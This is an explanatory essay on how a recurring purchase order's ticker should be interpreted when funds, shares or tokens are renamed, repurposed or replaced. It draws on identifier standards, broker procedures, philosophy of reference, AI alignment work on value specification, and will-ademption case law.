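# Whether a standing purchase order refers to a ticker or to the asset the principal believed in

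## What is a standing purchase order, and what does its symbol identify?

A standing purchase order is an instruction to buy a named instrument on a recurring schedule until someone cancels it. Brokers offer such orders under names like "recurring investment" or "savings plan", and crypto exchanges offer them for tokens. The principal is the person whose money the order spends and whose choice it records. The executor carries out the order and may be a broker, an exchange, a human agent or an AI agent with access to the account. The instrument is the share, fund unit or token that the money buys, along with the rights and rules attached to it. A ticker, or symbol, is the short code under which a trading venue lists the instrument.

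The principal gives the order once, and the executor may act on it for years. During that time, companies rename themselves, fund managers adopt new mandates, and developers replace one token with another. On each purchase date, the executor has only the order to go by, usually a sum, a date and a ticker, and must determine what that ticker now identifies.

Suppose a saver called Maya reads about a fund that invests in water utilities. In March she finds it in her broker's app under the ticker NWTR and sets up an order to buy $200 of it on the first of every month. (The fund and ticker are fictional.) She might have meant to buy whatever has that ticker at the time of each purchase, the particular fund that had it in March, or a fund of water utilities. The distinction doesn't matter as long as the same fund keeps the ticker and still invests in water utilities.

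### From a belief to a delivered instrument

Maya believes there is a fund that owns water utilities, and she wants to own some of it. She goes from that belief to a name, and from the name to a ticker. The broker's database matches the ticker to a record, which determines the units that arrive in her account. Any of these steps can go wrong independently of the others.

Names can move from one company to another. OpenFIGI's *金融工具全球识别码(FIGI)标准的分配规则* (2025), the Chinese edition of the rules for a family of instrument codes that Bloomberg administers, gives the example of Certegy Inc. Certegy bought a private company called Fidelity National Information Services and then took its name. A buyer who had heard good things about the old Fidelity and then searched for it by name would have found Certegy's shares.

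People also type the wrong ticker. Rashes (2001), in *Massively Confused Investors Making Conspicuously Ignorant Choices (MCI–MCIC)*, studied stocks with similar symbols, particularly MCI and MCIC. MCI was the ticker of MassMutual Corporate Investors, a closed-end fund that held mostly corporate debt, while MCIC was the ticker of the telephone company that everyone called MCI. Rashes found a significant correlation between the two in returns, volume and volatility over short intervals. Mistaken orders are the likeliest reason, because news about telephony has little bearing on a debt fund. The price distortions mostly reversed within several days, though there was some evidence of longer-lasting comovement, and arbitrageurs had only a limited ability to remove the distortions. This evidence is indirect, because the mistakes are inferred from market data and the people who made them can't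 be counted. In March 2020 the US Securities and Exchange Commission suspended trading in Zoom Technologies (ticker ZOOM), partly because investors were mistaking it for Zoom Video Communications (ticker ZM).

Someone who buys the wrong company by hand does it once. A standing order does it every month until somebody reads a statement.

A ticker identifies a security only in combination with a trading venue. OpenFIGI's rules show IBM's common stock under eight market-level codes, with symbols that include IBM, IBMA and IBM-RM, all tied to a single code for the share class. The broker's software has to match the ticker to one record in its database, and the timing of that lookup can change what Maya buys, even though her screen shows NWTR regardless. If the software looks up NWTR in March and stores the resulting record, every later purchase goes to the fund that had the ticker in March. If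 it stores only the four letters and looks them up each month, the money goes to whatever has that ticker on the day.

The last conversion, from record to delivered units, depends on several codes matching. OpenFIGI points out that traders use exchange tickers while settlement uses the codes of national depositories, so a change can reach one database before another. If the issuer has cancelled the old shares and issued new ones, someone has to decide whether the broker's record should now refer to the new shares or to nothing.

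Maya can also be let down even when every conversion works. If the fund's managers sell the water utilities in June and buy toll roads, the July purchase still delivers the instrument on the record, under the right ticker and name, but her belief that it holds water utilities is now false.

### Four kinds of change

In the mildest kind, only the name or ticker changes. OpenFIGI's rules give the example of a US-listed company whose ticker went from GNV to SAR while its shares stayed the same. The Nova Scotia Securities Commission's *What happens when a company name or stock ticker changes?* tells investors that such a change typically means very little and that the broker will update the account. It adds that investors should look into a name change if the company may have made it because its business changed. If Maya's fund became WATR with the same holdings, her main risk would be that the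 order stops.

An asset can change while its ticker stays the same, as with the toll roads or a token whose developers rewrite its supply rules. The ticker still resolves and the trade settles, so nothing alerts the executor's systems. The Nova Scotia advice to investigate whenever a ticker changes doesn't help the investor here, because the ticker hasn't changed.

Sometimes a new instrument replaces an old one. Two companies merge into a third, a bankrupt company cancels its shares and issues new ones, or a token's developers ask holders to swap it for a successor, as when Polygon's POL replaced MATIC. The old instrument then no longer exists or no longer has a market, and an order that names it either lapses or passes to the successor. Someone decides which happens, sometimes only by writing the code that handles the order.

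Finally, a symbol can pass to a different asset. The fund manager Roundhill listed a fund of metaverse companies as META until January 2022, and the company formerly called Facebook took the ticker that June. A monthly order that looked up META each time would have failed for some months and then resumed, buying that company's shares instead of the fund's. Some venues routinely reuse codes. CLZ2 referred to a crude oil futures contract for 2002 and later to one for 2012. In a Hong Kong example from OpenFIGI's rules, a company's shares move from code 2312 to 2987 and back, and 2987 then goes to a separate line of temporary shares. In crypto, the ticker LUNA passed to a new token in 2022.

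These changes can happen together. Robinhood's *Corporate actions tracker*, a broker's running log, lists a symbol change from OIBZQ to OIBZD for the depositary receipts of the company Oi, along with a 1-for-100 reverse split, in which holders receive one new share for every hundred old ones. The organisations that issue identifiers disagree on whether this is a relabelling or a replacement.

### What the identifier systems keep constant

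Because companies choose their own tickers and venues can reassign them, the industry uses other codes to settle trades. The CUSIP, used mainly for North American securities, has nine characters, of which six identify the issuer, two identify the issue and one is a check digit. The ISIN, its international counterpart, has twelve characters, starting with a two-letter prefix that usually stands for a country. The FIGI also has twelve characters. The Object Management Group's *Financial Instrument Global Identifier* (2026), the current version of the standard, defines it as a permanent code with no meaning of its own. A crypto token issued by a smart contract, which is a program on a blockchain, has a contract address that gives the program's location on that blockchain.

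The *ISIN Uniform Guidelines* (2025) from ANNA, the association of the national agencies that issue ISINs, determine when an ISIN changes. CUSIP Global Services' *CUSIP Permanence for Corporate and Mutual Fund Name Changes* does the same for CUSIPs, as do OpenFIGI's allocation rules for FIGIs. Tickers and contract addresses have no comparable rulebook, so their columns below describe what happens in practice.

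| Event | Ticker | CUSIP | ISIN | FIGI | Contract address |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name change | Often changes | Stays, since October 2021 | Stays for paperless securities | Stays | Usually stays |
| Reverse split | May stay or change | New code | New code, with local exceptions | Stays | Stays if the contract rescales balances; new if holders swap tokens |
| Merger | Absorbed company's ticker ends; the survivor's may change | New code if the merger creates a new legal entity | Absorbed company's code goes inactive; a newly formed company gets a new one | Neither company's code changes | Depends on how the projects merge |
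| Token migration | Issuer and exchange decide | No rule listed | No rule listed | No rule listed for the successor | New address |
| Change of fund strategy | Stays unless the issuer changes it | Not a listed trigger | Not a listed event | Stays | Stays |

The systems treat reverse splits differently, as that row of the table shows. A reverse split doesn't change the company or each holder's proportional stake, apart from the treatment of fractions. ANNA and CUSIP Global Services nevertheless require a new code, while under OpenFIGI's rules no corporate action ever changes a FIGI. Meyn, in *The benefits of CUSIP non-permanence*, complains that users of different systems therefore see one security in two different ways, and argues that codes which change with corporate actions are critical to efficient markets. She sits on CUSIP Global Services' board of trustees, so she isn't neutral, but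 the new code has an obvious practical use. Whoever settles a trade needs to know whether the 500 shares due are old ones or new ones worth a hundred times as much. An analyst who wants ten years of unbroken price history would prefer the FIGI. Maya has neither need, because her $200 buys about the same stake in the same company before and after the split.

The treatment of name changes shows how much of this is convention. CUSIP numbers used to follow the alphabetical order of issuers' names, and until October 2021 a company received a new CUSIP if its new name fell elsewhere in the alphabet. DTC (2022), the US securities depository, noted that under the old procedure a renamed company's shares got new codes while its bonds kept theirs. The shares and bonds themselves had not changed. The Object Management Group had settled the same point for the FIGI years earlier in *Historical Names*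 (2015), a resolution on the standard's wording, which adopted the line that changes in names are "simply that, changes in names".

A change of ISIN can have legal effects even when the company's business continues. The EU limits the share of trading in an instrument that may take place without published quotes. According to *DVC and corporate actions* (2018), guidance from ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, an instrument whose ISIN replaces another after a corporate action counts as newly admitted to trading, and ESMA excludes trading under the old ISIN when it calculates that share.

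The bottom row of the table matters most for someone in Maya's position. Under ANNA's test, two holdings share an ISIN if they are fungible, which means that they rank equally in all respects, including rights such as voting, selling and receiving payments, and that a holder can exchange one for the other at any time. A unit of the fund issued in March and a unit issued after the switch to toll roads meet this test, since both now represent the same portfolio with the same rights. ANNA's list of corporate actions covers mergers, splits, redemptions and the transfer of securities from one issuer to another (which doesn't change the ISIN of a paperless security), but not a change in what a fund invests in. The list leaves this out because an ISIN exists so that two parties can agree on what one owes the other on settlement day, and anybody's reasons for wanting the security don't affect that.

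### Why a finer code helps only in part

It would help if Maya's order used an ISIN or a FIGI instead of a four-letter ticker. An order keyed to either code would not have followed META from Roundhill's fund to Facebook's shares. ANNA forbids the re-use of ISINs, although its list of national practices allows codes for Australian warrants to be reused after at least 45 business days. OpenFIGI allows no re-use of FIGIs. But neither code can show whether the asset it identifies has changed.

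A symbol identifies a token even less reliably than it identifies a share. On Ethereum, the developer who deploys a token chooses its name and symbol. ERC-20, the usual technical standard for tokens, makes both fields optional and does not check for duplicates, so anyone can deploy a second token with the same symbol. Wallets and exchanges therefore tell tokens apart by contract address, which is unique on its blockchain. (Bitcoin and ether are native to their own blockchains and have no contract address.) An ISIN can be less specific than a contract address. ANNA requires the tokenised version of a security to carry the ISIN of the original, so the ISIN alone does not distinguish a share from a token that represents it.

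But a token's rules can change while its unique address stays the same. The code at an Ethereum address is ordinarily fixed once deployed, so developers who want to be able to fix bugs split the token into two contracts. The first, called the proxy, sits at the public address and records who owns what. It also stores the address of the second contract, which contains the rules, such as who may issue new tokens, whether anyone can freeze an account, and whether there is a cap on supply. When a user sends an instruction to the proxy, the proxy runs the second contract's rules on its own records. Whoever controls the proxy, often a company or a vote of token holders, can upgrade the token by replacing the stored address with that of a new rules contract. From the next transaction, the token runs on the new rules, but its address, symbol and balances stay the same. If NWTR were such a token and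 Maya had bought it for its fixed supply, an upgrade could remove the cap between two monthly purchases, and an order keyed to the contract address would still go through.

Migration causes the opposite problem. The developers issue a replacement token from a new contract, usually at a fixed exchange ratio, so the old address is wrong even if the rules have hardly changed. An order that uses the old address will fail or buy a token that other holders are abandoning.

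A newer code, the Digital Token Identifier, is meant to bring some order to this. ISO's *Digital token identifier (DTI)* (2025) specifies the data that tie each token one-to-one to its identifier, and a catalogue summary, iTeh Standards' *Digital token identifier (DTI)*, lists contract addresses and records of forks (splits of a ledger into two) among the fields. According to introductory slides from Etrading Software (2021), a token's origin on the ledger makes it unique for this purpose. By that criterion, a token reissued from a new contract should count as a new token, while a token whose rules change at the same address should count as the same one. The slides also state that the identifier offers no warranty on a token's features, purpose or value, though Maya would have wanted someone to watch the features.

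### How two platforms handle a new symbol

Dinari supplies partner platforms with tokens that represent shares. In *Ticker Changes*, it tells partners to identify each asset by Dinari's own stock_id, never by its ticker, and to treat the ticker as display text. When a company's symbol or CUSIP changes, Dinari disables the old token, issues a new one, and rejects every order for the asset until it has updated its records to the new identifier. Partners then update their own records, including the token's address, and continue using the same stock_id. A rebranding alone can therefore change a tokenised share's contract address, and Maya's standing order would rely on Dinari's decision to keep the stock_id constant. If the first of the month came while Dinari was rejecting orders, her order would fail and the partner's software would have to try again later.

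DriveWealth, which provides brokerage services to other companies' apps, has a simpler procedure. According to DriveWealth's *Symbol changes*, it marks the instrument inactive after the market closes on the last day under the old symbol, then rejects any new or queued orders under that symbol. Its other codes for the same instrument may update separately later. An app that kept sending NWTR after the fund became WATR would get an error every month. This failure is safe because no money goes to the wrong place, but Maya stops investing until the app corrects the symbol. The protection presumably lasts only while the old symbol is out of use. If another issuer took NWTR and the app was still sending it, the order could buy that issuer's instrument.

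Both procedures are for cases where the label changes but the asset stays the same, and Dinari checks that this is what happened. It warns that a name change sometimes comes with a reverse split. Before it reopens trading, it verifies that the asset is active, that all its records refer to the current asset, that no orders or positions were affected, and that share quantities are unchanged. These checks cover only the bookkeeping, so a water company that changed its name because it had sold its waterworks would pass them all and return to trading under the same stock_id.

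## What did the principal choose: the symbol, the asset or its features?

Maya's order gives a sum, a date and the letters NWTR, which can be read as at least three instructions. Under the symbol reading, she told her broker to buy whatever has the ticker NWTR on the day of purchase. Under the object reading, she told it to buy the fund that had that ticker in March, whatever ticker the fund has now. Under the description reading, she told it to buy that fund for as long as it has the features she chose it for, such as owning water utilities.

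Adding dates makes the difference clearer. Let b(NWTR, t) be the instrument that has the ticker NWTR on date t, and let F be the features Maya chose the fund for.

- Symbol reading: buy b(NWTR, today).
- Object reading: buy b(NWTR, March).
- Description reading: buy b(NWTR, March) if it has F today, and otherwise buy nothing.

In March all three lead to the same purchase, so Maya has no occasion to choose between them, and the app doesn't ask.

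| Change | Symbol reading | Object reading | Description reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fund becomes WATR and keeps its holdings | Nothing, until another issuer takes NWTR | The fund, as WATR | The fund, as WATR |
| The fund keeps NWTR but swaps water utilities for toll roads | The fund | The fund | Nothing |
| A successor replaces the fund | The successor if it takes over NWTR, otherwise nothing | The successor only if it counts as the same instrument | The successor only if it counts as the same instrument and owns water utilities |
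| NWTR passes to an unrelated chipmaker | The chipmaker's shares | The old fund, under its new ticker | The old fund, under its new ticker, while it owns water utilities |

Platforms already follow one reading or another, though they don't describe it that way. DriveWealth's treatment of old symbols matches the table's first cell, while Dinari's constant stock_id fits the object reading. The third row depends on when a successor counts as the same instrument, and the law has its own tests for that.

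### Wanting this one and wanting one of a kind

Quine (1956), in *Quantifiers and Propositional Attitudes*, found a similar ambiguity in the sentence "I want a sloop". The speaker may want a certain sloop, or may want what Quine calls "mere relief from slooplessness", in which case any sloop will do. He called the first sense relational and the second notional. Philosophers now usually call them de re (about the thing) and de dicto (about what is said). His first formulation of the difference turns on where "there is" goes:

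- Relational: there is an x such that x is a sloop and I wish that I have x.
- Notional: I wish that there is an x such that x is a sloop and I have x.

A broker's order form doesn't show whether the principal wants a particular asset or any asset with certain features. Some languages mark this distinction in their grammar. In Quine's Spanish example, someone looking for "un perro que habla" (indicative) has a particular talking dog in mind, while someone looking for "un perro que hable" (subjunctive) would take any dog that talks.

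Maya's want is relational under the object reading. Under the symbol reading it is notional, but the kind of thing she wants is odd, namely things with the ticker NWTR. If she wanted just any water fund, that would be a fourth instruction, "buy anything that has F". The description reading is narrower because it starts from one particular fund and adds a condition.

Quine also noticed a difficulty with relational attitudes. In his example, a man called Ralph has glimpsed someone in a brown hat and suspects him of being a spy. Ralph also knows of Ortcutt, a pillar of the community whom he once saw at the beach, and believes that Ortcutt is not a spy. The man in the brown hat is Ortcutt. If we describe Ralph's beliefs as relations to the man himself, under any name, then Ralph believes of Ortcutt both that he is a spy and that he isn't. Quine accepts both statements but denies that they show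 Ralph to have a contradictory belief.

The same thing could happen to Maya. After the switch to toll roads, she reads a newspaper article about a toll-road fund and decides never to invest in it. The article doesn't give the ticker, and she doesn't realise that the fund is hers. She now wants to buy the same fund every month and also never to buy it. The object reading picks out the right fund, but it doesn't help the executor decide between the two wants, because they differ only in how Maya thinks of the fund. So even a want for a particular thing may depend on a description.

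### What the words pick out and what the speaker has in mind

In *Reference and Definite Descriptions*, Donnellan (1966) argued that a phrase like "the book on the table" has two uses. A speaker who uses it attributively means whatever fits the phrase. A speaker who uses it referentially has a particular thing in mind and needs the phrase only to help the listener identify it.

He applied this to orders. Someone says "Bring me the book on the table", but the book is beside the table. If the speaker used the phrase referentially, the listener can bring that book, ask whether it is the one the speaker meant, and turn out to have obeyed. But suppose the speaker has just heard that somebody put a book on a prize antique table where nothing should be put. If there is no book on that table, nobody can obey the order, even by bringing a book from beside it.

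"NWTR" in Maya's order is short for "the instrument with the ticker NWTR". If she used it attributively, the symbol reading is right. If she used it referentially, the object reading is closer, and after the fund becomes WATR her broker can buy it under the new ticker, just as the listener in Donnellan's example can bring the book from beside the table. But that listener comes back and asks. A standing order usually has no step for asking, so the executor acts on a guess and the purchase settles.

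Knowing whether Maya had a particular fund in mind in March wouldn't settle the matter, as an example from Donnellan shows. Suppose Jones is on trial for killing Smith and everyone believes he is guilty. A speaker says that Smith's murderer is insane, and argues that anyone who killed in that way must be. If the murderer turns out to be somebody else, the speaker can still claim to have been right, provided the real murderer is insane. The speaker used the phrase attributively while believing that it described Jones. Having a candidate in mind makes the referential use likely, but does not guarantee it.

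Donnellan allowed that a speaker can refer to something unsuitable. Suppose a speaker sees a figure in the distance and asks whether the man with the walking stick is the professor of history. If the stick is an umbrella, the question still has an answer. If the man is a rock, the speaker has still referred to something, but the question doesn't suit a rock. If there was only a trick of the light, the speaker has perhaps referred to nothing. An outdated ticker is like the umbrella, and cancelled shares are like the trick of the light. The toll-road fund is like the rock, because the order still picks it out but it may be the wrong kind of thing to buy.

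Kripke, in *Speaker's Reference and Semantic Reference* (1977), explains such cases differently. Two people see Smith in the distance and mistake him for Jones. One asks, "What is Jones doing?" and the other answers, "Raking the leaves." The semantic referent of "Jones" is Jones, the man the name refers to, but the speaker's referent is Smith, the man they are talking about. Kripke traces the difference to two intentions. Each speaker has a general intention to use "Jones" for Jones and a specific intention to talk about the man in the distance, and wrongly believes they are the same man.

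Maya also had two intentions in March. She meant to use NWTR as the market uses it, and she meant to buy the fund she had read about. Unlike the people watching Smith, she was right that the two coincided. Her order goes wrong only because it remains in force after the ticker passes to a different asset. The misidentification cases don't settle whether each monthly purchase is a fresh use of the ticker or the executor is still carrying out what Maya said in March. On the first reading, the order arguably names the asset that has the ticker now, and on the second, the one that had it in March. The second reading seems better to me, since Maya says nothing in June. A note from March that asks someone to call "the head of the school" doesn't obviously change its meaning when the school appoints a new head, but the reader has to find out whether the writer wanted the person or the office.

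An executor can't observe what Maya had in mind. Smit (2018), in *Speaker's reference, semantic reference and public reference*, adds a third notion, public reference, which fits an executor's position better. It is whatever the cues available at the time of speaking indicate that the speaker means. In Maya's case, the cues might include the fund's name on the confirmation screen, its fact sheet and the search that led her there. If she typed "water" into the search box and the app kept a record, the executor has evidence about F as well as about the fund. If the app stored only the four-letter ticker, most of that evidence is gone.

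### When a name moves

In the cases so far, people misapplied words whose meaning stayed the same. Gareth Evans, in *The Causal Theory of Names* (1973), discussed a name whose reference changed. He was responding to Kripke's account, on which a name gets its bearer at some initial naming and then passes from speaker to speaker, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. According to Evans, "Madagascar" originally named part of the African mainland, but Marco Polo applied it to the island, believing that he was following local usage. As Sattig summarises the objection in *Proper name change* (1998), an unbroken chain leads from us through Polo to the mainland, so on Kripke's account "Madagascar" should still name the mainland, but it plainly names the island.

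According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, Evans thought a correct account of naming needs a causal component, but found the unamended causal theory inadequate. In his amended version, a name refers, roughly, to the dominant source of the information that speakers associate with it. European sailors and mapmakers associated "Madagascar" with information that came from the island, so the name came to refer to the island.

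Kripke replied that a present intention to refer to a given thing can override the older intention to use a name as one's predecessors did. Burgess, in *Madagascar revisited* (2014), dates the decisive shift to the sixteenth century and compares the case with another of Kripke's examples, in which a man called Schmidt really proved the theorem that made Gödel famous. In that example "Gödel" still refers to Gödel, even if all that most people believe about him is that he proved the theorem. Burgess explains the difference by distinguishing de re from de dicto beliefs and intentions. Presumably the mapmakers had intentions about the island itself, whereas people who know only the theorem have no comparable intention about Schmidt. Michaelson (2022) defends a version of the causal theory meant to accommodate Evans's objection.

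What a ticker refers to changes more abruptly than what "Madagascar" referred to did, because a venue reassigns the ticker on a known date and nobody has to make a mistake. But an executor that resolves an old order with today's symbol table is in much the same position as Polo. It takes over someone else's word, assumes that it is following that person's usage, and attaches the word to something new. Everybody now uses META for Facebook's parent company, but that doesn't change what a saver meant by it while Roundhill's fund had the ticker.

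Evans's amendment also has the awkward consequence that what Maya means by "my NWTR" may depend on whether she reads her statements. At first, nearly everything she associates with NWTR comes from the water fund. If the chipmaker takes the ticker and she reads its results every quarter for five years without cancelling, most of her information will come from the chipmaker, and she may well mean its shares. If she never opens a statement, her information will still come mostly from the water fund. So her failure to cancel is, by itself, poor evidence that her order now refers to the chipmaker's shares.

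### Which reading suits which principal?

The symbol reading suits someone who wants whatever a list designates. A person who buys an index fund, for example, accepts that the index provider will replace some of the companies in it. But the provider follows criteria that the buyer can read and accept, while an exchange that gives an unused ticker to a new issuer isn't choosing anything on Maya's behalf. Few people have a reason to want whatever bears four particular letters, though one exception is a trader who hopes to profit from the mistaken orders that Rashes inferred from trading in MCI and MCIC. That trader may know exactly which fund has the symbol but want the fund only because of it.

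The object reading better serves someone with a lasting commitment to a particular thing. An employee who buys her employer's shares every month may want to continue when the company moves from printers to software. More generally, anyone who buys a share knows that managers will make decisions after the purchase, and a buyer who dropped a company at every change of plan would hardly be investing in it. Accepting the managers' discretion is therefore arguably part of what the buyer chose. This argument is weaker for a fund marketed on one kind of holding, and it doesn't apply to a principal whose only reason for buying has gone. Under the object reading, Maya's executor would go on buying toll roads for years because they were held by the fund it had correctly identified.

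The description reading avoids that result, and a good linguistic argument supports it. Delia Graff Fara, in *Specifying Desires* (2013), considers the report that Fiona wants to catch a fish. The report can be true even though catching a poisoned minnow would satisfy none of Fiona's desires. She wants a fish that is fit to eat and big enough for a meal, so "to catch a fish" describes her desire correctly but incompletely. Similarly, "Maya wants to buy NWTR" can be true even though units of a toll-road fund satisfy none of her desires. If we insist that she got what she asked for, we treat a true but incomplete report of her desire as a complete one.

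Fara's argument shows that there can be unstated conditions, but an executor can't work out from it what they are. The baseline, meaning the instrument's features on the day Maya gave or last confirmed the order, includes her fund's holdings, fee, dividend policy, manager and level of risk. Most of these probably didn't matter to her, and she never wrote down which did. One way to narrow the list is to ask whether she would have placed the order in March if the fund had then been as it is now. That question easily settles the case of the toll roads. It is much less helpful if the fund has gone from 100% water utilities to 70%, or if its fee has risen by a tenth of a percentage point, since Maya herself might not know the answer. She may never have thought about some of her conditions, just as Fiona needn't have thought about poison.

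Hindsight can also change what a principal thinks the unstated conditions were. If the fund falls by 40%, Maya may sincerely say that she only wanted a fund that would hold its value, and blame the broker for every purchase. An executor can't follow conditions that appear only after the results. The description reading is workable only if F covers features of the instrument that someone could check on the purchase date, such as its holdings and rules, and leaves out what the principal hoped the price would do. Even then, the executor needs a threshold, and a natural one is a material change, meaning a departure from the baseline large enough that it could reasonably alter the principal's decision to buy.

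### Stopping and substituting

Suppose the executor establishes that NWTR has sold all its water utilities, and that Maya chose the fund because it owned them. The executor then has a reason to stop buying NWTR. It might also notice that another fund, AQUA (also fictional), owns the companies NWTR sold. Does the same discovery permit the executor to buy AQUA?

Maya's instruction doesn't authorize the executor to buy AQUA. The instruction was "buy this fund if it has F", so once the fund no longer has F, the instruction no longer calls for a purchase. It implies nothing about any other fund, even one that has F. To buy AQUA, the executor would need the notional instruction "buy some fund that has F", which Maya didn't give. The same reasoning applies to Quine's sloop. If a buyer orders the sloop at berth 4 and the yard turns it into a ketch by adding a second mast before delivery, the buyer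 has a reason to refuse it, but the yard isn't entitled to deliver the sloop from berth 9 instead and bill the buyer for it.

The executor also needs to know much more to substitute than to stop. To stop, it only has to find one feature that Maya required and the fund has lost, but to substitute, it has to know that AQUA has every feature she required, including those nobody recorded. AQUA may charge three times the fee, borrow to increase its returns, or hold a company she boycotts. Her order underspecifies what she wants, as Fara's argument would lead us to expect, so the executor can often learn enough to stop but rarely enough to substitute.

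Stopping the purchases can also harm Maya. If she is saving for retirement, a year of idle cash may cost her more than a year in a slightly different water fund would, which gives the executor a strong reason to tell her quickly. It is also a reason for order forms to offer a fallback, such as "if this fund changes its strategy, buy a broad index fund instead", which would make substitution part of what she chose. Her wish to save for retirement doesn't by itself select AQUA, because thousands of funds are compatible with it. Agency law governs what an executor owes to a principal's present wishes, as opposed to her old instruction.

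The asymmetry doesn't prevent following a renamed fund from NWTR to WATR, because it is the same fund. Maya's order covers only future purchases, so a reason to stop buying is not by itself a reason to sell. She may prefer to keep her old units for tax reasons or simply to wait.

### Two accounts from AI alignment

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue what people actually want, have met a general form of this problem. John Wentworth described one version in a 2020 essay and called it the pointers problem. He argues that people's values are a function of latent variables in their models of the world, which are things they believe in but don't observe directly. For example, someone who cares about a friend's happiness cares about the happiness itself, and a convincing smile is only evidence of it. To serve such values, an AI system has to work out which things in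 the real world, if any, correspond to the variables in the person's model.

In Maya's model, the fund owns waterworks. She observes only a ticker, a price chart and a balance, which can all stay the same even if the fund no longer owns any waterworks. An executor that aims only to increase her balance of NWTR is therefore pursuing her evidence instead of what she values. Wentworth's "if any" covers a further possibility. Maya may believe that her $200 builds new pipes, when the fund merely buys existing shares from other investors. Nothing the fund has ever done would then correspond to what she valued, and the order would have missed its purpose from the first purchase.

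The pointers problem describes what an executor would have to find out, but provides no general method for finding it out. It also concerns what a person values, not what she has authorised. An AI agent with a perfect model of Maya's values might know that she would be happier with AQUA, but she would still not have told it to buy AQUA.

Peter de Blanc, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), starts from an agent that replaces its model of the world with a better one. If the agent's goal refers to states or objects in the old model, it may have no clear meaning in the new one, and the agent has to translate the goal before it can plan. De Blanc proposes looking for a mapping between the two models that preserves, as nearly as possible, how actions change the state of the world and what the agent then observes. Each new state inherits its value from the old states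 that it maps to. If φ(s | s′) is the probability with which the new state s′ maps to the old state s, the translated utility function is

U_new(s′) = Σ_s φ(s | s′) · U_old(s).

This gives a sensible answer for a simple token replacement. If every holder exchanges one old token for one new token with the same rules, the state "holds ten new tokens" maps to "holds ten old tokens" and inherits its value. A ledger split is harder because a holder of ten tokens now has ten on each branch, and "the token" in the old goal could mean the token on either branch. The mapping might give each meaning a probability of one half. An executor could then put $100 of Maya's $200 into each branch, although she never chose an even division and might care about only one of them.

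De Blanc's method has a more basic limit here. The crisis he describes begins when an agent's model changes, but in this case the fund changed, and Maya's model could already describe a fund that sells waterworks and buys toll roads. An executor whose model contains only tickers, prices and balances wouldn't detect a crisis. Pressing "buy" still produces units of NWTR at the quoted price, so the mapping that best preserves actions and observations matches the fund after the switch to the fund before it and carries over its full value. To get a different result, someone would have to add the fund's holdings to the model beforehand, and they would first need to know that Maya cared about the holdings.

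## When does the law treat a changed thing as the same thing?

Since at least the eighteenth century, courts have had to interpret written instructions, many of them wills, about things that changed before anyone carried out the instructions. Someone may leave "my Ohio Fuel stock" in a will, and by the time they die the company may have merged, split or disappeared. Like Maya's broker, whoever administers the estate must decide what a few words written earlier cover now.

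A specific gift in a will, such as a particular holding of shares, fails if the thing is gone, because nothing else can satisfy the gift. Lawyers call this ademption. A general gift, such as $1,000, survives because the estate can pay it from any of its assets. When a specific gift fails, the intended recipient gets no money instead, and whatever replaced the thing goes to the residuary beneficiary, who inherits everything the will doesn't otherwise give away.

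### Shares that changed before their owner died

The best-known test comes from *Slater v. Slater*, a 1907 English decision that Justice Linn of the Pennsylvania Supreme Court recounted in *Horn's Estate* (1934). A man left someone the interest on money invested in, among other things, the Lambeth Water Works Company. Before he died, the Metropolitan Water Board took over the company under an act of Parliament and gave him its own stock in return. The judge, Cozens-Hardy, said a court must look for the thing given and, if it can't find it, may accept only something that has changed "in name and form only" and is "substantially the same thing". The court held that the takeover was in substance a sale, so the gift failed. In *Estate of Tillmann* (1909), a California court pointed out that the Board also took in other properties and had additional sources of revenue.

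The Board went on supplying water, so its stock may have had every feature the man cared about. That didn't help the intended recipient, because the court was looking for the thing itself, not a good replacement. Maya's executor is in a similar position if it finds that AQUA owns the waterworks NWTR has sold.

In *Horn's Estate*, Horn's will of July 1926 left A. W. Clemens "my Ohio Fuel Corporation stock", then 209 shares. That November, Ohio Fuel and another company combined their property in a new company, Columbia Gas & Electric Corporation. Horn received 33 preferred and 73 common shares in Columbia for his stock, after settling the fractions in cash. A split and a stock dividend later turned the 73 common shares into 228. Columbia then moved some of its property, reportedly oil and gasoline, into a fourth company, and Horn received a certificate for 45 of that company's shares. He died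 in 1932 owning no Ohio Fuel stock.

Clemens's executors traced each of these holdings back to the original 209 shares, but the court held that the gift had failed. It approved the lower court's finding that Horn's interest was now a different number of shares, of different classes, in two different companies. Linn contrasted this with a state bank becoming a national bank and a change in the par value of shares, neither of which had defeated a gift. He also relied on Horn's written agreement to the transfer of Ohio Fuel's assets, which he treated as helping to extinguish the shares. This second reason is weaker, because a shareholder who agrees to a consolidation hasn't obviously changed his mind about who should inherit, and in *Slater* the gift failed even though Parliament had authorised the takeover.

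Conversely, a thing can survive after losing much of what gave it value. The New York Court of Appeals' *In re Brann* (1916) concerned Alice Leavitt, whose 1908 will left "the 30 shares of stock of the Standard Oil Company owned by me" in trust for her brother and then for charities. In December 1911, after the US Supreme Court ordered Standard Oil of New Jersey to give up its subsidiaries, the company distributed their shares among its own shareholders. Leavitt still had her 30 shares and now also had shares in 39 other companies. By the time of the decision, these new shares were worth more than her original 30. The court held that the gift covered only the original 30 and that the new shares went to a friend, the residuary beneficiary. The court compared the distribution to a large dividend. Whether a court order had forced the distribution did not matter, because courts now looked to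 "the fact of change" and not to the owner's intentions.

Someone with a monthly order for Standard Oil shares would have been buying shares in the same company, under the same name, before and after December 1911, but each later purchase would have been a stake in a much smaller business. The rule in *Brann* can easily be used to identify the share, but not to decide whether the buyer's broker should buy another.

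### Does the test of form and substance work?

The Kentucky law professor Alvin Evans reviewed the American and English cases in *Effect of Corporate Transformation upon Ademption, Lapse, and Fiduciary Appointments* (1940). He found that courts usually let gifts of shares survive a merger or consolidation, so *Horn's Estate* was an exception. In one Kentucky case, a man had left someone shares in a bank that went through two consolidations. The recipient got the resulting shares and stock in a company that had taken over some of the banks' land.

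Evans thought such results were hard to reconcile with the official test. When a small company joins a large one, the managers, the risks and even the type of business may change, leaving "little more than a memory of the old corporation". Courts nevertheless called this a change of form. Evans concluded that the test "does not work" and that many of the decisions made more sense as attempts to give the recipient the economic equivalent of the original gift.

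Evans also noticed that a merger could have a different effect when the merged body was the recipient of a gift. In a New York case, a man left $100,000 to the Washington Heights Library, which gave its property to the New York Public Library and surrendered its charter before the money was due. The gift failed because the library he had named no longer existed. A gift of shares in a company that later merged in a similar way would usually have survived. Evans saw no good reason for the difference, and a Pennsylvania court had let a merged church keep its legacy.

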